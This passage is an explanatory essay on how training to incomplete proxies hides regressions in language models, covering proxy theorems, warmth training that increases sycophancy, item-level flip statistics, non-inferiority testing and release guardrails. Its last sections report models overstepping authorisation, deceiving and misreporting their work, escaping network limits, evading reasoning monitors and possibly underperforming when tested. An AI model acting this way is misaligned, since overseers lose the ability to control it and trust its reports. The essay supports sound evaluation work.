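Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

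The table of working hours shows the same process if a system starts at the top row and optimises tone. The tone score rises throughout, from 2 to 10. The value first rises from 16 to 25, because too little time had gone into tone, and then falls to zero. A developer who stopped early would find that optimising the proxy had helped.

An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster if that minimum is acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy can lead to an arbitrarily large loss. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which happens, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum.

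Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two because they are easier to measure. Overall utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy includes any other two of the four attributes.

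### Where the comparison with training is weak

A language model in training has no wage and no dislike of effort. Training updates change its parameters directly, whether or not this resembles an employee's choice. The advice to pay a fixed wage also has no obvious counterpart, since removing every reward would mean not doing reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear what corresponds to the theorem's fixed budget. A limit on response length can act as one, because a short answer has less room for both reassurance and caveats. But the theorem implies a trade-off only once resources have run out, and until then training can improve several qualities at once.

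The theorem also describes optimisation run to completion. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and many add a KL penalty for moving far from the old policy, so an omitted quality may never get near its minimum. The theorem does not predict when that quality will start to fall or by how much.

GPT-4o does not quite fit the theoretical model. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, but if the company's early assessment is right, the primary reward in training did discourage it, and other changes weakened that reward's influence. The theory gives a reason to expect losses in qualities that a score omits, but showing that they occur in language models requires an experiment.

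### Warmth training and factual accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on warmer versions of real ChatGPT responses. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from 1,617 conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original version.

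The tests covered general knowledge, resistance to common falsehoods, resistance to conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge (TriviaQA) and 8.6 points on medical questions (MedQA), and the increases on the other two tests were in between.

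The researchers also added statements about the user's feelings or relationship with the model, or statements of an incorrect belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
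| User states an incorrect belief | 11 |
| User states an incorrect belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests without added statements. Those averages are a better guide to ordinary factual questions. The paper also gives the gap on plain questions as 6.8 points in one comparison and 7.43 in another, but the discrepancy does not affect the pattern.

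Warm and original models scored about the same on two standard benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The only clear exception was Llama-8b, whose MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. For the other four models, a developer who checked only warmth, MMLU, GSM8K and refusals would have seen a Pareto improvement, with warmth rising and the other scores holding steady.

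MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only TriviaQA showed a general decline. One possible reason is that MMLU's multiple-choice questions leave little room for a conversational style to affect the answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GSM8K asks for free-text answers and its scores held up too. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it an open question which kinds of task are affected.

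Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers ran several controls. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, neutral versions of the same responses. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

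GPT-4o might also have dropped facts or caveats when it made the responses warmer, and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages by hand. The cold models are some evidence that such losses didn't cause the warm models' errors. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes the cold responses as the warm ones with the warmth removed, so any facts lost in the first rewrite would probably be missing from the cold versions too, yet the cold models stayed accurate.

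GPT-4o also graded the answers, although the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human judgments. The bigger limitation as evidence about multi-objective training is that the models learned from warm examples, with no competing reward for accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both qualities together but did not test this. Their experiment shows that accuracy can fall while scores on common benchmarks stay level, but not that warmth must reduce accuracy or that OpenAI's update failed for this reason.

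### Would more measures solve the problem?

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding the missing sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and a suitable one might well have caught the April update. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, and in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he asks what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. His question matters because a single test may capture only part of the behaviour.

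*Syco-bench* has four tests for sycophancy: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. A developer who used only one test could miss a decline in the other three. Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes both as exceptions. If spirituality made up 2% of a test set, a rise from 38% to 60% on that subject would raise the overall rate by less than half a percentage point.

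The number of possible tests soon becomes unmanageable. To study one effect, Ibrahim and colleagues combined four sets of questions with nine kinds of personal context, and tested each combination with and without an incorrect belief. This took 72 conditions for each model, even though the study covered only questions with clear answers.

A new measure also becomes less useful once developers optimise for it, whether by turning it into a reward or by keeping the training run that scores best on it. For example, a model trained on prompts like Thacker's question about plants could improve its score by learning to open with a brief objection and then agree with the user anyway. Keeping some tests out of both training and model selection reduces this risk, as long as developers do not keep adjusting the model in response to the results.

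Adding measures can still reduce the harm. Under the theorem about omitted attributes, any incomplete proxy can eventually fail, but some may be less bad than others at the point where a developer stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can do better by changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, to reward the attributes that would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example of the letters, when eight hours go to checking and two to tone, one more hour on tone is worth about four times as much as one more hour on checking. At five hours each, they are worth the same, so the employer should stop rewarding tone.

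This guarantee requires frequent reviews and a system that reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so improves one in the proxy. The designer must also know how much each attribute is worth in the current state. An employer who does not know how much checking is done cannot tell when to stop rewarding tone.

Another remedy in the same paper is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The KL penalty is a rough substitute, but a small overall change in the policy can still include a serious loss of honesty.

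People who use a model without a checklist can notice problems that no test covers. In the GPT-4o case, the only warning OpenAI reports having before launch was the experts' unease, and the company has since promised to give such impressions more weight in release decisions. OpenAI does not say in its account how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge from this case how reliable their warnings are.

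## Comparing two model versions item by item and group by group

Even when a developer tests for a quality, the average score can hide a loss. If both versions of the model answered the same questions, the developer can compare them one question at a time. A *negative flip* is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 100 are about medicine. The figures are invented.

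| Items | Both right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 750 | 50 | 70 | 130 | 80% → 82% |
| Medical, 100 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 80% → 50% |
| Other, 900 | 705 | 15 | 65 | 115 | 80% → 85.6% |

The new model scores two points higher overall, but its accuracy fell by 30 points on the medical items, which form a *slice* (a subset of items that share a property). Gains on the other 900 items more than offset the drop.

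### McNemar's test

Some flips happen by chance. A test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947 compares the two kinds of flip and ignores every item on which the versions agree. If b items are newly wrong and c items are newly right, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to be in either direction, so b and c should be similar. The statistic then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

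- All items: (50 − 70)² / (50 + 70) = 400/120 = 3.3
- Medical items: (35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 900/40 = 22.5

The overall improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while a medical result this lopsided would arise by chance about twice in a million tests. The medical slice gives the stronger result with a tenth of the items because 35 of its 40 flips are losses, compared with 50 of 120 in the whole set. The other 900 items give a statistic of 31.3 in the opposite direction, so the whole set combines two large changes that mostly cancel.

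Pairing the answers also reduces noise. The standard error of the difference between the two scores would be 1.75 points if the developer treated them as coming from separate sets of questions. Pairing lowers it to 1.1 points, because the versions agree on 88% of the items and those items add no noise to the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when developers compare a language model with a compressed copy of itself.

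Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for declines. It calculates the exact probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Their formula for the test's power also gives a rough guide to how many items a developer needs:

N ≈ 6.2p/δ²

If 12% of items flip between the two versions, an item-by-item test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 300 items to have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall, and about 1,850 items for a two-point fall. At the same flip rate, a slice of 100 items is only enough to reliably detect falls of almost nine points or more.

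### From image classifiers to language models

Research on negative flips began with image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks that had the same design and the same 78.3% accuracy but started training from different random values. Their results differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images without changing the overall accuracy. Even replacing an early network, AlexNet, with a far more accurate one produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

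Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to stay close to the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one experiment, it cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new model's error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the measure to text classification and found negative flips even after the slightest changes to training. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple studied what happens when developers replace a base model, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrain its small task-specific add-ons (adapters). Many of their tasks had right and wrong answers, but a summary can get worse without becoming wrong, so for summaries they compared how similar the old and new outputs were to a reference text. They reported how many items became less similar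 and by how much on average.

They also counted switches from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. Their adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%. During training, the adapter imitates the new model on tokens the adapter already predicts correctly and the old model on the rest.

The number of flips alone is a poor measure of decline. According to Kübler and colleagues, *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models stayed within two points of the original's accuracy even though many individual answers changed, and proposed tracking flips instead. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur in an unchanged model, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and software running it.

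The table shows how often answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The first three rows come from Kübler and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1 8B on about 25,000 items, and the fourth comes from Yan and colleagues. The last comes from *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), which compared successive versions of two open models. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

| What changed | Items that flipped |
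|---|---|
| Nothing (same model and command, run again) | 1.3% |
| Software, hardware or number of processors | 2.4–2.8% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 12.6% |
| Image classifier retrained from new random values | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B replaced by Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% |

Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B show why the direction of flips matters more than their total number. One flipped 8.7% of items and was as accurate as the original. The other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop that would occur by chance in about 2 of 100,000 tests. A developer who rejected any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both.

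Published flip rates also use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all items, which gives 5% in the invented example. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide them by the items the old model answered correctly, which gives 6.25%.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips on questions whose answers nobody has checked. They studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, ranking items by the new model's low confidence put a negative flip above another item 82% to 85% of the time, but only when the researchers knew which items the old model had right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. No other signal was consistently the best across tasks and updates. Developers therefore still need test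 items with known answers.

### Noise in generated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next. The totals were nearly equal, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched. Comparing the two runs as if they were different versions would have shown four negative flips and three positive ones.

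Cacioli reduced this noise by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. He borrowed a method from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in a question's success rate by the standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, he compared this classification with the usual practice of taking one answer per question with randomness turned off. The single answers missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. An item whose success rate falls from 90% to 60%, for example, may still give the right answer in a single attempt. About a quarter of the flips that single answers did show were within the noise. (The abstract describes these as 25% of unchanged items, but the counts make them about 5%.)

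The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised accuracy by 2.8 points. By Cacioli's measure, 306 items improved and 254 got worse. Shuffling the version labels could produce at least as many declines, so the 254 alone are weak evidence of a regression. His counts for Llama also need care, because he reports 426 reliably changed items in some places and 591 in another.

### How much noise is in the AIME result?

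The 5.2-point fall on AIME after GRPO training, which every composite score hid, came from 30 problems with 16 answers each, or 480 answers per version. If every problem had the same chance of success, p, the standard error of one score would be:

√(p(1 − p)/480) ≈ 2.3 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 3.2 points, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors. Random answering could contribute at most 3.2 points to the standard error, because problems that a model always solves or never solves add no noise. If half the problems were like that, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the fall would be 2.3 standard errors.

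The estimate leaves out several things:

- **The choice of problems.** Thirty others might have given a different result. If the effect of training varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, this alone would add a standard error of 3.7 points. Combined with the 3.2 points above, it gives 4.9.
- **The training run.** Another run with a different random seed would produce a different model. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on three objectives with three seeds, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. That was a different model and test, but it suggests that a single run could move by as much as the AIME fall.
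- **The choice of test.** AIME had the largest fall of five tests, and the largest of several noisy changes tends to exaggerate.

The other two models in that experiment also lost accuracy on AIME, and the three fell by an average of 7.0 points. Randomness in the models' answers contributes at most about 1.8 points of standard error to that average, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. All three models were tested on the same 30 problems, so the result may still be specific to those problems.

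A developer who has the per-problem scores can improve on this estimate by dividing the standard deviation of the 30 changes by √30. The resulting standard error accounts for both the randomness in the model's answers and the choice of problems. Treating the 480 answers as separate items in McNemar's test would be a mistake, because answers to the same problem are not independent. Kübler and colleagues offer a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong. None of these methods accounts for differences between training runs, which the developer can measure only by repeating the training.

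Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Verma found that expanding an evaluation from 36 to 500 items changed the ranking. Suppose two models differ by five points and disagree on 20% of items. The worse model would score higher about a quarter of the time on a 36-item test, but less than 1% of the time on a 500-item test.

### Choosing slices in advance

A developer can compare two versions group by group only if somebody has labelled the groups. In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) used the term *hidden stratification* for unlabelled subgroups within a diagnosis, on which a model can fail while its overall score stays high. For a language model, topic, language and prompt length are obvious labels to start with.

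Cacioli divided his questions into physics, law, psychology and economics before testing. Llama 3.1 improved in three subjects but got worse in physics, where 66 questions improved for every 100 that declined. Qwen 3 got worse in law. Both updates raised the average score, so a physics student or a lawyer who relied on it could have switched to a model that was worse in their subject.

Each extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm. With 50 slices and a 5% threshold, a developer should expect two or three to look worse even if nothing changed. Multiplying each p-value by the number of slices is a simple correction. The medical result in the invented example remains significant after this correction, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values and aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are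 false, below a chosen limit.

Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining several tests into one decision:

- The pooled test adds up all the flips as if they came from one test. It works best when a decline is spread evenly.
- The max-drop test takes the test with the strongest evidence of a fall and uses simulation to allow for having picked it. It works best when only one ability has declined.
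- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two.

In the invented example, the pooled test would raise no alarm because the total improved, while the max-drop test would flag medicine. Similarly, the pooled accuracy of a copy of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights fell by only 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. Since the researchers tested more than a dozen variants, one result like this could be chance. They also suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

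They also recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, to save computing time. On MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of 12,032 items never changed in ten noisy runs of the original model. The remaining items still captured more than 85% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. This shortcut is riskier after retraining because it would remove items that test abilities the old model had completely mastered, and retraining could damage those abilities.

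### Searching for slices automatically

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of items with unusually high error rates. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding groups whose error exceeds the overall level by a set amount and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The search needs data the model was not trained on, because a model may make almost no mistakes on its training examples. To look for regressions, a developer can count an item as an error only if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong.

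A search through many groups will always find some that look bad. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested this on results from Claude Haiku 4.5. The search algorithm SliceLine found a group of questions in LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, where the model got 93% wrong. But none of the 41 properties tested on that benchmark, such as question type and document size, had a confirmed link to errors.

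Their own procedure, JANUS, works as follows:

1. It divides the test items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, it measures how much error rates differ between items with and without each property.
3. It shuffles the property labels many times to see how large a difference can arise by chance.
4. Properties with large enough differences go on to the holdout set, where the difference must point the same way and reach at least 10 points.

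In one analysis, a property of LongBench v2 questions was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates on the discovery set but only a five-point difference on the holdout set. The developer would have badly overestimated the pattern if they had measured it only on the items that suggested it.

JANUS produces both false positives and false negatives. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no true pattern remained, it confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. It also confirmed a true 15-point difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. With about 150 items, the difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to find it 80% of the time. Finding nothing on a test of this size is therefore poor evidence that no slice got worse.

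A confirmed slice can still have a misleading name. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on all the items that fit the slice's description. If an algorithm finds 12 failures and someone labels them "questions about dosage", the developer should collect other dosage questions and test the model on those too.

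Language models can also propose patterns, with similar problems. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods that use one AI model to look for patterns in another's behaviour. Depending on the method, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then had each method use half its queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. They required stronger evidence for each pattern when a method was allowed to propose more of them. This reduced the share of false patterns to about 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. A refined version, DISCO, bases the required evidence on the number of patterns actually tested, and it found more true patterns under the same limit on the share of false ones.

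### Checks during training

A developer can also look for declines during training by plotting each reward separately. This takes little extra work, since the algorithm already calculates the rewards, and it shows when one falls as the total rises. The plots cannot show a loss that the rewards don't measure. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Each curve is also an average over prompts, so a decline on medical questions could be hidden in the correctness curve, as it was in the invented test.

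In Lu and Jiang's joint training, accuracy began to fall after about step 30 but still ended far above its starting point. Recording how far each objective has fallen from its own peak catches losses like this. The peak of a noisy curve is partly luck, though, so it helps to average neighbouring evaluations. The check also can't detect an objective that rose more slowly than it could have, because there is no drop to measure.

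Held-out measures are tests that play no part in the reward. They can reveal that a model has learned to earn a reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure, as in Verma's run. They still miss any quality that nobody thought to test. Running them often enough to catch a decline early also means using small samples, so the results are noisy, like those of a 36-item test.

Training on one objective alone shows how much of a decline comes from combining objectives. In Lu and Jiang's control, accuracy-only training finished ahead of joint training by nearly six standard errors with three seeds per setting, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. The control has to run as long as the main training, because between steps 20 and 40 the two settings were only four points apart, at 0.51 and 0.47, and a developer who stopped there to save money would have seen little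 reason to worry. A full set of controls needs a separate run for every objective and seed, which is affordable for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but rarely for a large commercial one.

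## Deciding on a release when one measure has fallen

A developer who finds that a score has fallen still has to decide whether to release the model. A rule of releasing it unless the fall is statistically significant works poorly with small tests, which rarely find anything significant. Suppose a model has really lost three points on some quality, and 12% of items flip between the two versions. A one-sided test on 100 items, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the loss only about 22% of the time, so a developer following the rule would release the worse model almost four times out of five. With a smaller test, this would happen even more often.

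### Showing that a fall is small enough

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to show that any fall is smaller than the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest fall they are willing to accept, which they fix before the test. If δ is the true change in the score and M is the margin, the hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: δ ≤ −M (the score has fallen by the margin or more)
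- Alternative: δ > −M (it has fallen by less, stayed level or risen)

The new model passes only if the results rule out the null hypothesis. In practice, the developer calculates a lower bound for the true change and checks that it is above −M. For paired items, a one-sided 95% bound is approximately:

lower bound = d − 1.645 × √(p/N)

Here d is the observed change, p is the share of items that flipped and N is the number of items.

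Suppose the developer set a margin of 2 points and tested both versions on 1,000 items. The new version gets 65 items newly wrong and 55 newly right, so 12% of the items flipped and accuracy fell by 1 point. McNemar's statistic is (65 − 55)²/120, or about 0.8, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. But the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the lower confidence bound on the change is −2.8 points. The true fall could plausibly be larger than the margin, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority, but the test was too small to show that the model is unacceptable either.

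The two kinds of test can agree or disagree in every combination. All four rows assume that 12% of items flipped.

| Items | Observed change | Lower bound | Significant fall? | Non-inferior with a margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.8 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | −1 | −2.8 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −3 | −4.8 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | −1 | −1.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the fall is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than 2 points.

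To reduce the margin of error from 1.8 points to 1, the developer needs about 3,250 items (1.645² × 0.12 / 0.01²). An observed fall of 1 point would then put the bound at −2, exactly at the allowed margin. That is still too few items for planning, because if the true fall is 1 point, about half of all tests will show a larger one and the model will fail. An 80% chance of passing with that true fall would take about 7,400 items. If the model has not changed, about 1,850 items give the same chance, and 1,000 items give a 57% chance.

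The result means little if the developer picks the margin after seeing the data, because a margin of 3 would have let the model in the example pass. Setting the margin beforehand means deciding how much loss in this quality the other gains justify, which statistics can't determine. A margin also allows the slow drift that Lin warns about, in which small accepted losses add up over successive releases. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the latest one, would reveal this drift.

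### Twenty measures at once

Most releases involve many measures, and errors that are tolerable on one test become a serious problem on twenty.

Suppose a developer tests 20 independent measures and blocks the release if any of them shows a significant fall at the 5% level. If the model has not changed on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer could lower the threshold for each test to 0.25%, which would bring the overall chance down to about 5% but make real falls easier to miss. On a test with 1,850 items, the chance of detecting a two-point fall would drop from 80% to 37%.

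Requiring every measure to pass a non-inferiority test can lead a developer to reject most good updates. If there are 20 independent tests and each has 90% power, meaning that a sound model passes it 90% of the time, the chance that a sound model passes all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Real measures are seldom independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, both problems are milder than these figures suggest.

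### Guardrail metrics

Internet companies face the same decision when they test product changes on live users. In an A/B test, one group of users gets the change, another keeps the old version, and the company compares the two groups on several metrics. A *guardrail metric* is one the company may not be trying to improve but does not want to fall by more than a set amount.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the decision rules that the music-streaming company Spotify uses. Under these rules, each metric has one or more roles. The example here is a change meant to make people listen to more music.

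| Role | Example | What a release requires |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric significantly improves |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Music minutes, podcast minutes, share of users with a crash | No metric gets significantly worse |
| Quality | Whether the two groups have the planned relative sizes | The check finds no fault in the experiment |

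The podcast guardrail is there because people might listen to more music by listening to fewer podcasts. Total listening could still rise and hide the drop in podcast listening.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a release is judged on several metrics, the tests on the success metrics should be made stricter, because any one of them can produce a false success. The tests on the guardrails don't need to be. Suppose podcast listening has really fallen by the full margin. The company can release the change only if the podcast test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, and adding other guardrails can only lower the chance of release.

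The power of each test needs correcting. If the company wants a sound change to pass all 20 guardrails at least 90% of the time, it can divide the permitted 10% of failures by 20, which leaves 0.5% per test and so requires 99.5% power. With the flip rate and margin from the earlier example, and no true change in the measures, this raises the number of items per measure from about 2,600 to about 5,350. The 90% guarantee holds even if the measures are correlated.

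Guardrails are also on the deterioration list, so Spotify's rule would stop a release if a guardrail metric passed the non-inferiority test but still fell significantly, as in the 10,000-item row above. This makes the rule stricter than the margin suggests. With enough users, any real fall becomes significant, however small, so the rule would stop a release even over a harmless fall that the margin allows.

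Other companies combine metrics into a single number, called an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues object that this number takes long research and broad agreement to design, can be hard to interpret, and usually leaves out metrics that only need to avoid getting worse. The evidence for their own approach consists of proofs and simulations, which establish its error rates but not whether it helps Spotify make better products.

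### OpenAI's blocking rule

A test is *blocking* if a bad result stops the launch. Before May 2025, OpenAI tested its models for hallucination and deception but, by its own account, used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. This applies even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions, and even when A/B results look good. OpenAI also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and list known limitations when it announces smaller updates.

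The statement specifies which qualities can stop a launch but not how far they have to fall. Because it sets no margin, it is more like a commitment to take certain evidence seriously than a rule like Spotify's.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and called it its most aligned model yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

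A 0% result is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. If a model never oversteps in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without overstepping. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of trials next to the result.

A different test gave the opposite result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Both tests concern whether a model stays within authorised limits, so a guardrail based on only one of them would have been misleading.

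OpenAI's published safety material for GPT-6 Astra also reports that the model's monitorability (broadly, how well its conduct can be followed by watching it work) had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol. That is a large improvement if the monitoring worked equally well on both models, but if it worked less well on Astra, some of the reduction may be misbehaviour that the monitoring missed.

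On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays the report, the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or used external tools and services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

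Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a balance between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when a task gets hard. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for scope, authorisation and communication with users.

These falls were visible to OpenAI, which had ways of detecting them and did not let the gain in persistence make up for them. This is how its 2025 promise was supposed to work. The press reports give no scores, though, so outsiders can't judge how large the falls were or whether OpenAI had set the threshold in advance.

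Jain described a tension between two qualities but didn't identify anything in the training that caused the faults. Training the model to be less lazy may have made it overstep, which would be compatible with Jain's remarks, but Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. The decision to shelve the model is separate from an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions. According to Mint, OpenAI said that incident involved a different model.

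### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version on 17 November, after it had resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. The model came with a system card, the developer's account of its safety tests and known risks.

The table lists the gains that OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* beside findings from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The findings are as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

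| Quality | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Multistep professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | 5.2 points higher |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 9 points higher |
| Long professional projects (GDPval v2) | 6.2 points higher |
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reporting its work | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Regressions, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
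| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a decline in a closely related quality. The two decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.2 may still report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did. But the card's overview compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so it does not show how much of the fault OpenAI fixed or whether it accepted a lower standard.

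Greater awareness of being tested makes the alignment row harder to interpret. A non-inferiority test assumes that the score means the same thing for both versions. If the new model detects more tests and behaves better during them, a similar score could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz goes further and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That is possible, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

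Mowshowitz similarly suspects that the model may have noticed it was being tested and underperformed on some biology tests, where scores fell slightly. These tests measure knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in its own tests, so the fall may not reflect a real loss of ability. Mowshowitz also asks for more curiosity about why scores fell, which is fair because a developer who doesn't know the cause of a regression may well train it into the next model.

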